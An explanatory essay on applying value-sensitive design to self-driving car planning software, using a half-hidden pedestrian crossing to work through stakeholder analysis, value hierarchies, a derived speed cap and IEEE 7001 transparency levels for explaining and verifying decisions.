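# Value-sensitive design for explainable and verifiable decisions in self-driving cars

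## Why a self-driving car's decisions are hard to inspect, and what value-sensitive design offers

A self-driving car uses software in place of a driver to locate the car, detect what is around it, choose a manoeuvre, and operate the steering and brakes. At the end of 2026, several companies run such cars as taxis in American cities with nobody at the wheel. Value-sensitive design (VSD) is an older and more general design method that identifies what matters to the people a technology affects and carries it into the technical requirements. VSD is relevant to self-driving cars because their decisions affect people who had no part in making them, and because outsiders, and sometimes the engineers themselves, find it hard to establish why the software made a particular decision.

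### From sensors to steering

*The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a text by the robotaxi company Zoox reprinted in CleanTechnica, lists five functions in the company's driving software. Localisation finds the car's position. Perception uses sensor readings to identify nearby vehicles, people and objects and how they are moving. Prediction estimates where each of them will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that choice into steering and braking. Zoox's software predicts up to eight seconds ahead, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. According to The Robot Report, it recalculates its predictions every tenth of a second and passes them, with weights attached, to the planner.

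Planning is the decision layer of the software. It chooses a manoeuvre, while other parts perceive the road and move the wheels. Most questions about values arise in planning, although an error in perception or prediction can make a manoeuvre wrong even when it was a sensible choice given the information the planner had.

Engineers can build these functions in two different ways. In a modular system, each function is a separate program that passes on output a person can read. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes early designs in which a programmer decided what to record about each nearby vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the car misjudged a merge, an engineer could open the record and see whether perception had missed the signal. But somebody has to choose these variables in advance,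 and Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, told the publication that no such list is enough to make a good driver.

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path with few or no hand-written steps in between. During training, a program compares the network's output with what happened in a recorded driving situation, then uses the error to adjust a very large set of numbers in the network so that its output comes closer to the recording. No programmer decides what information the network extracts about a nearby vehicle, and the network may represent that vehicle as a long list of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning.

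The two categories overlap more than the companies' publicity suggests. According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a training method, which engineers can also use for a system of several modules. Inspecting a decision depends on having readable results at some stage between the sensor input and the planned path.

By its own description, Zoox stays closest to the modular pattern among the main driverless services. It adds a collision check that uses separate perception and algorithms and can intervene if the planned path is unsafe. Zoox has carried the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025 and began rides for employees, their friends and families in Santa Monica in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Waymo, which the newspaper ranks first in the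 field, uses a hybrid design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which training signals flow from end to end. The model also produces explicit objects and road-layout elements that other software can check. A separate onboard layer then verifies the model's proposed paths.

Tesla takes the end-to-end approach furthest. In late 2025, its vice-president for AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a single network that combines perception, planning and control (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). By November 2026, Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, up from 42 in May (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). Wayve, a British company that also trains one model for the whole driving task, has carried passengers in London since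 September 2026, though its partner there, Uber (2026), describes the rides as supervised.

### The values in an ordinary decision

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing where a parked van blocks its sensors' view of part of the kerb. If the car keeps its speed, its passengers arrive sooner and the driver behind has no reason to brake, but anyone who steps out from behind the van is at risk. Slowing down reduces that risk but delays the passengers and the traffic behind by a few seconds on every such street, even though there is usually nobody behind the van.

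Any speed the planner picks balances these people's interests in some way, even if nobody at the company discussed it. In a modular planner, a single number may set that balance, such as a penalty for delay that an engineer adjusted until the ride felt smooth. In an end-to-end model, the balance comes largely from the recorded driving. If most drivers in the recordings passed half-hidden crossings at the speed limit, the network will tend to do the same.

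Elluswamy has written that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", a reference to the philosophical puzzle about whom a runaway trolley should hit. One of his everyday examples is deciding what to do about a puddle when the oncoming lane is empty. At a conference covered by Understanding AI, he said Tesla dropped its earlier modular code partly because it found human values so difficult to write down. He says a network learns those values from human driving instead.

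This argument has some merit, since experienced drivers slow for hazards they could not easily put into a rule. But the recordings show what drivers did, and the person waiting behind the van is a pedestrian. In *The normativity of automated driving*, a case study of how norms enter technology, Eriksson considers technology as a regulator of urban space. On a street full of identical robotaxis, the cars' usual speed at half-hidden crossings would work much like a traffic rule that pedestrians had no say in.

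### Transparency, explainability and verifiability

People who ask for more "open" driving software can want transparency, explainability or verifiability. Transparency is access to information about how a system works or what it did, whether or not the recipient can understand it. Explainability is the ability to give a particular person an understandable and true account of why the system made a decision. Verifiability is the ability to show, by proof or systematic checking, that a system meets a stated requirement.

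A company could make its driving network transparent by publishing every number in it, but a pedestrian who read the file would still not know why the car slowed. Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* that a user may not understand a transparent system, and that an explanation therefore has to suit the person who receives it.

Waymo's onboard check makes its cars' decisions partly verifiable without making them explainable. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path would break a limit or risk a collision. The company can therefore check that a path stayed within the limits without knowing why the main model chose it. Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so the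 assurance it gives depends on someone establishing that it catches the paths it should.

Engineers may also be able to explain a fault that their earlier checks missed. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a recall notice on file with the American road-safety regulator, traces the problem to prediction. At speeds over 40 mph, the software could place too much confidence in its prediction of what another vehicle would do. Separate modules make such a cause easier to find, but in this case the explanation came after the collision.

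### Four forms of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) gave three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. The article was about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the reasons apply reasonably well to self-driving cars.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. For example, Wayve's diagram of its software includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI looked for details of how it works and found none. Disclosure would remove this opacity, but it would also reveal some of the company's trade secrets.

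Technical illiteracy also makes a self-driving car's decisions hard to inspect. Most passengers and pedestrians cannot read program code, so giving them the code does not help unless somebody interprets it for them.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from the nature and scale of machine learning, and it affects even experts with full access to the system. An engineer at Waymo or Tesla may have every number in the network and all the training data, and still be unable to tell which of them made the car approach a crossing at a particular speed. Waymo gives this as its reason for avoiding a pure end-to-end design. The company has a commercial interest in contrasting itself with its rivals, but the difficulty is real. Elluswamy likewise conceded that Tesla's old modular software was much easier to debug.

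*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), a study of how European vehicle approval handles automated driving, adds a fourth form of opacity, that of behaviour that emerges when a car interacts with an open physical environment. No laboratory can reproduce all these interactions, so an inspector could understand every component and still not know how the car will behave in traffic.

Several possible examples come from 2026. In May Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio, Texas Public Radio reports. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes; Zoox had been running that software on public roads since 23 April. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026,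 *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The cars had driven into active construction zones in several incidents, and Waymo paused its freeway service in every market and filed two recalls, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas As Waymo Pauses Freeway Operations This Week*.

How well these cases fit Eriksson's heading is debatable, because floods, smoke and closed lanes are familiar hazards and better testing might have caught all three faults. Still, each fault turned up in software already driving on public roads, and publishing the code beforehand would probably not have revealed it.

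### What value-sensitive design is

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop VSD at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as part of the study of how people use computers. They and later colleagues, including Alan Borning and David Hendry, developed it into a method for technology of any kind. VSD is based on the premise that technology is never neutral between values, as the half-hidden crossing illustrates. It has traditionally defined a value as what a person or group considers important in life. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits has objected that this definition is vague and lets designers mistake people's preferences for moral values.

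*About VSD*, an account of the method by its practitioners, separates direct stakeholders, who use or build the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. For a robotaxi, indirect stakeholders include pedestrians, cyclists and the drivers of other cars. The distinction matters because product designers ordinarily listen mainly to customers, and indirect stakeholders such as the person behind the van are not customers.

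VSD proceeds through three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual investigation** asks who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and where those values might conflict. At the crossing, a team would name the pedestrian's safety and the passenger's time, and decide what it means by "safety": avoiding collisions only, or also avoiding frights.
- **Empirical investigation** studies the people themselves, with interviews, surveys and observation. Umbrello and Yampolskiy note that it should cover the gap between what people say they want from a design and what they care about in practice. Passengers might tell an interviewer that they welcome caution and then complain about a slow ride.
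- **Technical investigation** looks at how the technology supports or obstructs the values. A camera on the roof may see over a parked car but not over a van, and no amount of goodwill in the decision layer changes that.

Designers repeat these investigations because a result in one can require changes to the others. A team might start by requiring the car to detect every pedestrian well before the crossing. If the technical work shows that the sensors cannot detect pedestrians behind the van, the team must ask how much delay passengers and following drivers would accept so that the car can approach more slowly. Trial runs might then show that drivers behind the slowing car overtake it at the crossing, so a measure intended to protect pedestrians puts them in more danger. Umbrello and Yampolskiy recommend prototypes and small deployments to find such unwanted effects, with another round of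 investigation whenever one appears.

VSD can contribute a statement of what the car ought to do and for whose sake, which an inspection needs, although it does not make a neural network readable. Verification needs a specific requirement, and "drive safely" is too vague to test. An explanation needs reasons that its recipient recognises as reasons, and research with stakeholders is one way to identify them. Umbrello and Yampolskiy propose pairing VSD with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that explicitly stores its information about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to.

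### The running example

With some figures added, the crossing can serve as a test case for the whole process. A car is travelling along a street with a limit of 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, and nears a pedestrian crossing partly hidden by a parked van. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, the car's sensors will detect them only when the car is 10 metres away. At the limit, the car covers that distance in about 0.9 seconds, enough for roughly nine rounds of prediction at the rate The Robot Report gives for Zoox. The car is carrying a passenger, and another vehicle is behind it. The decision layer has to choose a speed before it has any evidence of whether someone is standing behind the van.

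## Finding the stakeholders and learning what they value

Before a design team can choose a good speed for the half-hidden crossing, it has to work out whom that speed affects and what those people care about. VSD includes both steps but has no single procedure for them. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Researchers usually reported doing a "stakeholder analysis" but rarely explained how they did it.

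### Listing the people a decision affects

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) asks designers to record how the technology might help or harm each group of stakeholders and why they included that group. The reason for leaving a group out can matter just as much. Direct stakeholders are fairly easy to list because they use the system. Indirect effects spread much further, so the team has to search for the groups most affected. For instance, one project on a phone app for bus passengers identified the bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders.

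The search is easier for one driving situation than for "self-driving cars" in general. A first list for the crossing might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Type | Goal at the crossing | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Direct | Arrive on time, without hard braking | Mobility, comfort |
| Remote support staff | Direct | Few calls about cars that will not move | Manageable work |
| Person behind the van | Indirect | Cross without injury or fright | Safety, calmness |
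| Person crossing slowly, perhaps with a stick | Indirect | Have time to reach the other side | Equal access |
| Driver following the car | Indirect | Predictable braking and little delay | Safety, mobility |
| Cyclist overtaking the van | Indirect | Room to move out | Safety |
| Van driver | Indirect | Somewhere to unload | Livelihood |

The last column is guesswork until somebody checks it, and the guesses may reflect the engineers' values more than those of the people on the street. Friedman and colleagues therefore distinguish between the values a project has openly committed to, the designers' own values, and the stakeholders' values. On one project, a computer simulation of land use and transport, the designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the team had committed to treating environmental and economic values even-handedly. They scheduled regular design reviews to keep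 that commitment.

VSD also offers a list of 13 values as a starting point, including human welfare, privacy, autonomy, calmness and universal usability. Cociancig and Heuer found that researchers took values from such lists, the literature or their own outlook more often than from stakeholders. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15, but no study addressed universal usability. A self-driving car team that also ignored universal usability would probably overlook the person with the stick at a crossing.

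### Asking people directly

The usual VSD interview has prepared questions but lets the interviewer follow up. According to Friedman and colleagues, a typical question asks whether some feature is "all right or not all right", and then why. The reason is often more useful than the verdict. For example, a pedestrian might object to a robotaxi passing at 25 mph because it startles her, even though she trusts it to stop, and that problem needs a different remedy than if the car were endangering her. To explore a tension, the interviewer can describe two people who disagree, give each one's reasons, and ask the interviewee which one they resemble.

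Some interviewers vary one quantity in steps. Researchers studying online public records asked people how comfortable they were with searches by state, city, neighbourhood and home address. A team working on the crossing could similarly ask about speeds of 25, 20, 15 and 10 mph and note where the answers change. Participants can also switch roles. In a study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, people answered first as a parent whose family used the app and then as a parent whose child's friend was being monitored. Robotaxi passengers could likewise answer a second time as pedestrians.

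*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026), a study of hired e-scooters, shows one way to consult indirect stakeholders on a shared street. The researchers interviewed six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter provider, for about half an hour each. They recruited the road users from the city centre, where scooter trips were densest, so that they would describe streets they knew. Interviewees repeatedly mentioned sharing space as a source of tension, and cyclists complained that inexperienced riders were unpredictable. The sample was small, however, and all six pedestrians were under 35. Cociancig and Heuer report that small and unrepresentative samples are a common problem in this kind of work, because interviews take so much time and money.

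Surveys reach more people but in less depth. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, on the grounds that ignoring their views could make streets feel less safe and discourage walking and cycling. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) instead consulted experts, who worked through an online questionnaire during a video call while the researcher mostly kept quiet to avoid steering them. Experts can judge whether a manoeuvre is sensible and lawful, but they are less well placed to say how it feels to a pedestrian.

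When no stakeholders are present, a team can use prompts such as Envisioning Cards, which Friedman and others developed. Each card has a title and a picture on one side and a short design exercise on the other. The original 32 cards cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. A pervasiveness card might lead engineers to ask what happens at the crossing once every car on the street is a robotaxi. The second edition, which the VSD Lab at the University of Washington published in 2024, has five suits and a blank card for new prompts, and its examples of stakeholders include humpback whales and oceans. CSIRO's *Envisioning Card*, an entry in a catalogue by Australia's national science agency, rates the cards as cheap and easy to share, but hard to scale to large teams or complex AI systems and open to their users' biases. The cards can remind engineers that somebody may be standing behind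 the van, but the engineers still have to guess what that person would say.

### The Stanford workshop

In 2016 NHTSA asked makers of self-driving cars to explain, voluntarily, how they had handled "ethical considerations", by which it meant conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies objected that no engineering method existed for this, and the agency dropped the request a year later. Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*. They thought value-sensitive design too open-ended for engineers, who want efficient, reliable and consistent procedures, so they organized it into a fixed sequence of short exercises. After seven trial workshops, five of them at a large technology firm, they ran a study at Stanford with 16 people, mostly engineers, from companies connected with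 the automated-vehicle industry. The participants worked for four hours in groups of three or four, and the researchers put colleagues from the same company in different groups.

The design problem was a crossing. A car is 100 feet (about 30 metres) away under a 25 mph limit, which leaves about 2.7 seconds at full speed, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% probability of stepping out. What should the car do? Each group first spent 15 minutes on the problem without any method, using a pack that contained California's law on pedestrian crossings and curves for stopping distance and injury. After a short presentation, the groups went through these steps:

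1. Each group took five minutes to list direct and indirect stakeholders, aiming for at least 20. In a ten-minute discussion, the groups then borrowed from one another's lists.
2. Each group chose three to five stakeholders and wrote down their goals and values. Goals are concrete, such as getting home, and values more abstract, such as mobility or legality.
3. The group described up to four tensions by completing a sentence of the form "value 1 conflicts with value 2 because …". For example, the pedestrian's mobility conflicts with the passenger's mobility because neither can have all of it without holding up the other.
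4. The group tried to resolve one tension by dissolution, compromise or trade-off.
5. The group sketched a solution and presented it to the others. A solution could be technical, but it could also be a design principle or a plan to consult stakeholders.

Dissolution means finding a way to satisfy both values, such as building a footbridge over the road. A compromise partly satisfies each value, and a trade-off satisfies one at the expense of the other. At the crossing with the van, slowing to a moderate speed would be a compromise, while crawling past every parked van would be a trade-off in the pedestrian's favour. A parking ban beside the crossing would come close to dissolving the tension, because the sensors would then have a clear view of the kerb. Only the city can impose the ban, which is one reason Friedman and colleagues include laws and policies among the things a VSD project may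 try to change.

In a recorded discussion at the end, participants said the exercises had helped them look beyond the obvious stakeholders, and several thought they could use parts of the method at work. One said that project teams usually favour one group implicitly, and that naming the tensions in a separate step had made them justify the choice. However, some found it much harder to name values than stakeholders, and some wanted more examples of how a compromise differs from a trade-off. Participants also complained that they had "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders" and worried that personal bias had determined their selection. Millar and colleagues had deliberately withheld such a process so that groups would not just pick the most obvious people. They argue that engineers benefit from practice in making uncomfortable but justified choices.

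The study is evidence that engineers can follow the procedure in a morning and like it, but much weaker evidence that the procedure improves designs. It had no comparison group, so four hours of ordinary discussion might have done as well. The stakeholder lists grew after the first exercise, but that exercise asked for solutions, while the later one asked for 20 stakeholders. The evidence of usefulness comes mainly from what participants told the method's developers that same day, and nobody followed up with the participants at their companies.

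The engineers also spoke for all the stakeholders they listed. No one took part as a pedestrian, and no one who had impaired sight or walked slowly was there to correct them. One participant saw the problem, remarking that people might give surprising answers if asked, and might then behave differently from what they said. The workshop is best used to draw up interview questions.

### Generating conflicts from a model

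In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) use software to search for conflicts and then take the results to stakeholders. They formally define a conflict as a situation in which, given what the agent believes, no available course of action clearly meets its goals better than the alternatives. An agent can fail to recognize a real conflict or believe in one that doesn't exist.

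In one example, a cyclist feels intimidated when self-driving cars pass too close. Developers first write down rough assumptions about what stakeholders value. They might assume that the cyclist values comfort, and model a car that gives comfort only weak priority so that conflicts show up. Second, they build a simplified model of the encounter that includes each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions, such as what the car believes to be a safe distance. Third, they use simulation or reachability analysis, a systematic search through the states the model can get into, to find situations in which the car obeys the law but still causes discomfort. Fourth, they show these scenarios to stakeholders, perhaps as animations, and vary details such as the lighting and the road surface. Cyclists might then explain that splashing, noise or a blocked path bothers them, which developers could not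 have learned from the distance alone. Finally, developers correct the model and the assumed values, and repeat the search and the consultation until the results match what stakeholders expect.

The same search suits the crossing with the van. The model would contain a pedestrian who wants to cross and believes the car has seen her, and a car that represents the kerb as empty. The search would reach a state in which both enter the crossing. That conflict is real, but the car has not detected it, so a planner that weighs only detected conflicts would miss it.

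This method gives stakeholders something more definite to react to than the Stanford exercises do, and it can find situations that nobody in a meeting would think of. It also lets stakeholders decide what makes them uncomfortable. However, the search can only find conflicts among things included in the model. If the model has no puddles, the cyclist has to bring them up. Rakow and colleagues also do not say who decides when the model reflects stakeholders' expectations well enough to stop. They use the cyclist as an illustration and report no trial with real cyclists, so there is less evidence for this method in practice than for the workshop.

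The paper does provide a way to find values that everyone missed at the design stage. Once cars are on the road, people can report behaviour they dislike, and developers compare the report with the car's logs. If the logs hold only distance and speed, developers may be unable to explain a complaint about a close pass, so they add road conditions or splashing to the logs and check again. The paper also proposes value-aligned operational design domains, which state the conditions in which a car may act on a given order of priorities.

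### The Moral Machine and its critics

The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Players saw a self-driving car that could not avoid a crash and chose which of two outcomes it should cause. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, fitness and number, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers could estimate how much changing it (from old to young, say) shifted the probability of a choice on average, with the others held constant.

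Researchers still use the data. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 such scenarios and measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human averages. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a voter with 24 numerical weights, which researchers estimate from its players' choices. A country counts as approving a policy for the car if the policy matches the country's preference in more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong opinion. This gives a procedure for collective consent, but using one set of weights per country hides all disagreement within the country.

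One weakness of the experiment is its sample, which the *Reporting Summary* (2018) describes as self-selected internet users who visited the site. Collecting tens of millions of answers does not correct for the absence of people who did not visit.

The format of the questions has drawn more criticism. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that players appear to want to save some kinds of people over others because they are forced to choose between two victims. When players can also choose to treat people equally, many do. Paulo and Bigman accept this finding but point out that "equal" treatment is ambiguous. It could mean ignoring everything about the people involved, drawing lots, or counting each life as one and saving the larger group. They propose asking about impartiality instead.

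Another objection is that real cars rarely have to choose between two certain deaths. According to Inside Science, the researchers reply that the dilemma still arises statistically, because over millions or billions of ambiguous situations a car's habits will lead to more deaths among either cyclists or passengers. This reply is correct but incomplete. Speed at half-hidden crossings is one such habit, but most of the game's factors describe who gets hit, and the car nearing the van has no information about the person behind it. The planner's designers need to know how much delay people would accept to reduce a small risk to a stranger, and the nine factors include neither delay nor the probability of harm. A few dozen interviews about speeds past parked vans would probably help them more than the game.

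### Whose values count

The Stanford participants' complaint about narrowing the list has a longer history in philosophy. Manders-Huits (2010), in *What Values in Design?*, objected that VSD has no clear method for identifying stakeholders and risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, develop the second objection, arguing that data can show that people hold a value but not that they should. If interviews found that most pedestrians on the street were content for cars to pass the van at 25 mph, the finding would be useful, but it would not settle whether that speed is fair to a child who steps out.

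VSD's supporters have several replies. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* says that the method treats moral values as valid whether or not a group holds them. A society's belief in slavery, for example, does not make slavery acceptable. This answers the charge that VSD merely counts opinions, but designers must still find out which values are valid in this way. According to Cociancig and Heuer, VSD's founders once held that some values are universal but later declined to say definitively whether any are. Friedman and Hendry decline to adopt one ethical theory, arguing that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement" and that an uncommitted method can adapt to different projects.

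Umbrello (2018) argues in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* that people's moral intuitions are not enough to judge a new technology, but that designers need them to find out what is at stake.

Other writers accept the criticism and add an ethical theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes a version for healthcare robots based on the ethics of care, with its elements of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* and *Refining Value Sensitive Design* draw on the capability approach, a way of judging arrangements by what they leave people able to do and be. Designers applying that approach to the crossing would ask whether an older resident can still walk to the shops.

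Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend mid-level ethical theories, which offer a handful of principles for one field, each binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. They argue that principles such as "maximise welfare" are too abstract to guide a design, and that reasoning only from case to case hides the principle that connects the cases. Designers make a mid-level principle specific by stating where, when, how and to whom it applies. People who disagree about ultimate foundations can often agree on mid-level principles, which helps a mixed team of engineers, lawyers and managers.

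Designers still have discretion under this proposal. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people rank and balance such principles differently, and they let practitioners choose the theory. Two companies could therefore choose different theories and set different speeds for passing the van. Still, a company that names its principles gives pedestrians, regulators and courts something definite to dispute, unlike one that hides a penalty for delay in the planner.

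A theory also cannot make a company listen to stakeholders. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) concede in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that VSD has not directly addressed power, and that researchers decide which stakeholders are heard, in what order and how. A robotaxi company that runs its own study also employs the people who choose the interviewees and set the cars' speed. VSD requires written reasons for leaving a group out, but this is a modest safeguard and only helps if somebody outside the company can read them.

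## Turning values into requirements that can be tested

Once a design team knows that pedestrians at the half-hidden crossing want safety, it needs to write a requirement that a car can pass or fail, and record how that requirement relates to what the pedestrians asked for. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, who teaches ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy as a tool for this.

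### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) describes the hierarchy's three levels. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is worth pursuing. Norms are in the middle and state what it means to respect a value in a particular context. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough to build and test. One of his examples, reported in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

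Someone had to judge that living space is the right kind of response to animal welfare, and then that 450 cm² is enough, because neither can be deduced from the value. A team should therefore record each step from value to requirement, with the reason for it, the person who decided and the alternatives they rejected. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a workshop with van de Poel, notes that a small group can do the translation if it records the process well enough to explain its decisions later. One participant suggested keeping the record online as a living document.

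According to the Delft institute's article, the three-level diagram leaves out the step of deciding what the value means. Van de Poel calls this step conceptualisation and distinguishes it from specification, which translates the value into norms and requirements. At the half-hidden crossing, "safety" might mean that nobody gets hurt, or that nobody has to face a serious risk. A car that passes the van at 25 mph a thousand times without hitting anyone has been safe in the first sense, but unsafe in the second sense every time somebody was standing there.

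A team can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking of any requirement, "for the sake of what?" This works even if the designers never discussed values. An engineer who finds a penalty for delay in an old planner might trace it to a norm about smooth rides and then to passengers' comfort, without finding any concern for pedestrians. The hierarchy can also show where people disagree. Two people who both want safety at the crossing may disagree about what safety means, about the norm, or only about a number, and measurements may settle a disagreement about a number.

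### A speed cap for the half-hidden crossing

For the crossing, a team might choose the second meaning of safety and adopt the norm that the car must be able to stop for anyone who steps out. To turn the norm into a speed, the team needs the distance the car takes to stop. During the reaction time *t*, while the software detects the pedestrian and the brakes begin to act, a car at speed *v* travels *v·t*. With steady braking at a rate *a*, it then travels a further *v²/(2a)*. The highest acceptable speed is the one at which these two distances add up to the sight distance *d*:

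*v·t + v²/(2a) = d*

Solving for *v* gives *v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)*. With *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 5 m/s² and *d* = 10 m, the cap is about 7.8 m/s, or 17.5 mph.

At the speed limit of 11.2 m/s, the car travels 5.6 m before the brakes act and another 12.5 m while braking, about 18 m in all. The pedestrian is 10 m away, which leaves 4.4 m for braking. The car therefore reaches her at √(11.2² − 2 × 5 × 4.4), or about 9 m/s, a fifth slower than when it started braking.

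The equation is physics, but every number that goes into it also involves a decision:

| Input | What measurement can settle | What somebody has to decide | Effect on the 7.8 m/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, 0.5 s | How long the sensors, software and brakes take | Whether to plan for the typical delay or the worst one | At 1 s: 6.2 m/s |
| Braking, 5 m/s² | How much grip the tyres have on that surface | How hard to jolt passengers and how much warning to give the driver behind | At 3 m/s²: 6.4 m/s; at 8 m/s²: 9.3 m/s |
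| Sight distance, 10 m | Where the van and the sensors are | How much room to leave in front of the pedestrian | Stopping 1 m short: 7.3 m/s |
| The norm, "able to stop" | How injuries rise with impact speed | Whether a slow impact is ever acceptable | Allowing impacts up to 5 m/s: 9.0 m/s |

An engineer who simply wrote "7.8" into the planner would have made all these decisions for the passengers, the driver behind and the pedestrian.

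The word "anyone" in the norm is also too broad. If a child runs out from behind the van when the car is only 5 m away, a car keeping to the cap would still hit the child at about 7 m/s. To stop in time, the car could be going no faster than 5 m/s, or about 11 mph. The cap protects only people who come into view while the car is at least 10 m away, and the team should write that in the document instead of "anyone".

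A finished requirement might read: "Where a parked vehicle hides part of the kerb at a marked crossing, the car shall travel at no more than 7.8 m/s from 10 m before the crossing until its sensors have a clear view of that kerb." Testers can pass or fail a car on this at a test track. A requirement to recalculate the maximum speed from the current sight distance and road surface would suit wet roads and other parked vehicles better, but testers would have to cover many more cases.

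The cap also delays the car by about a second and a half at each such crossing, if the car slows and speeds up gently, at 1.5 m/s², and keeps to the cap for 20 m. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, one expert's reasons included avoiding over-caution that disrupts traffic.

Tracing the requirement back to the norm behind it is useful when the car changes. Suppose a new roof sensor extends the sight distance to 14 m. The norm still holds, but the speed cap derived from it rises to 9.6 m/s. A team that had recorded only the old cap would not know whether it could safely raise it. Van de Poel includes new technical possibilities among the reasons a value's specification can change over time.

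### Requirements for explaining and checking decisions

Explainability and verifiability also need to be turned into testable requirements, and these depend on the audience. In 2021 the engineering body IEEE published a standard on transparency, IEEE 7001. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they helped to write. The draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). Each defined level describes a property, and an assessor only has to establish whether the system demonstrably has it.

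The draft uses "transparency" to mean that information is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 an interactive simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if …?" Level 5 has no definition. A designer can provide one of these without the others. The investigators' levels build on each other:

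1. A device records the scene around the machine before and during an accident.
2. A log stores sensor inputs, user commands and the machine's movements, with times.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools for visualising the log.

Applied to the speed cap, the scales suggest requirements like these:

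| Recipient | To explain the decision | To check the decision | IEEE 7001 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | On request, the car shall give its reason for slowing in one sentence | The screen shall show the current speed and the cap | Users, level 3 |
| Engineer | Each cap the planner applies shall carry the number of the requirement behind it | Automatic tests shall fail any run in which the car exceeds the cap | None |
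| Investigator | The log shall store each choice of speed and the reason for it | The log shall store the values of *t*, *a* and *d*, so that an investigator can recalculate the cap | Investigators, level 4 |
| Regulator | The documents shall state who chose *t* and *a*, and why | The regulator shall be able to repeat the company's tests | Certifiers, higher levels |

The draft has no level for the engineer because its scales cover only the people who benefit from the standard, and it treats designers and developers as the people who apply it. A company could therefore score well and still have software that its own staff struggle to debug. For the regulator, the lowest level requires documents showing how the company checked the system. Higher levels may require source code, test materials and, for a system that learns, details of its training data. For the pedestrian, who counts as a member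 of the general public, level 1 requires that people can recognise the machine as autonomous. Level 2 adds information about its sensors and the data it keeps.

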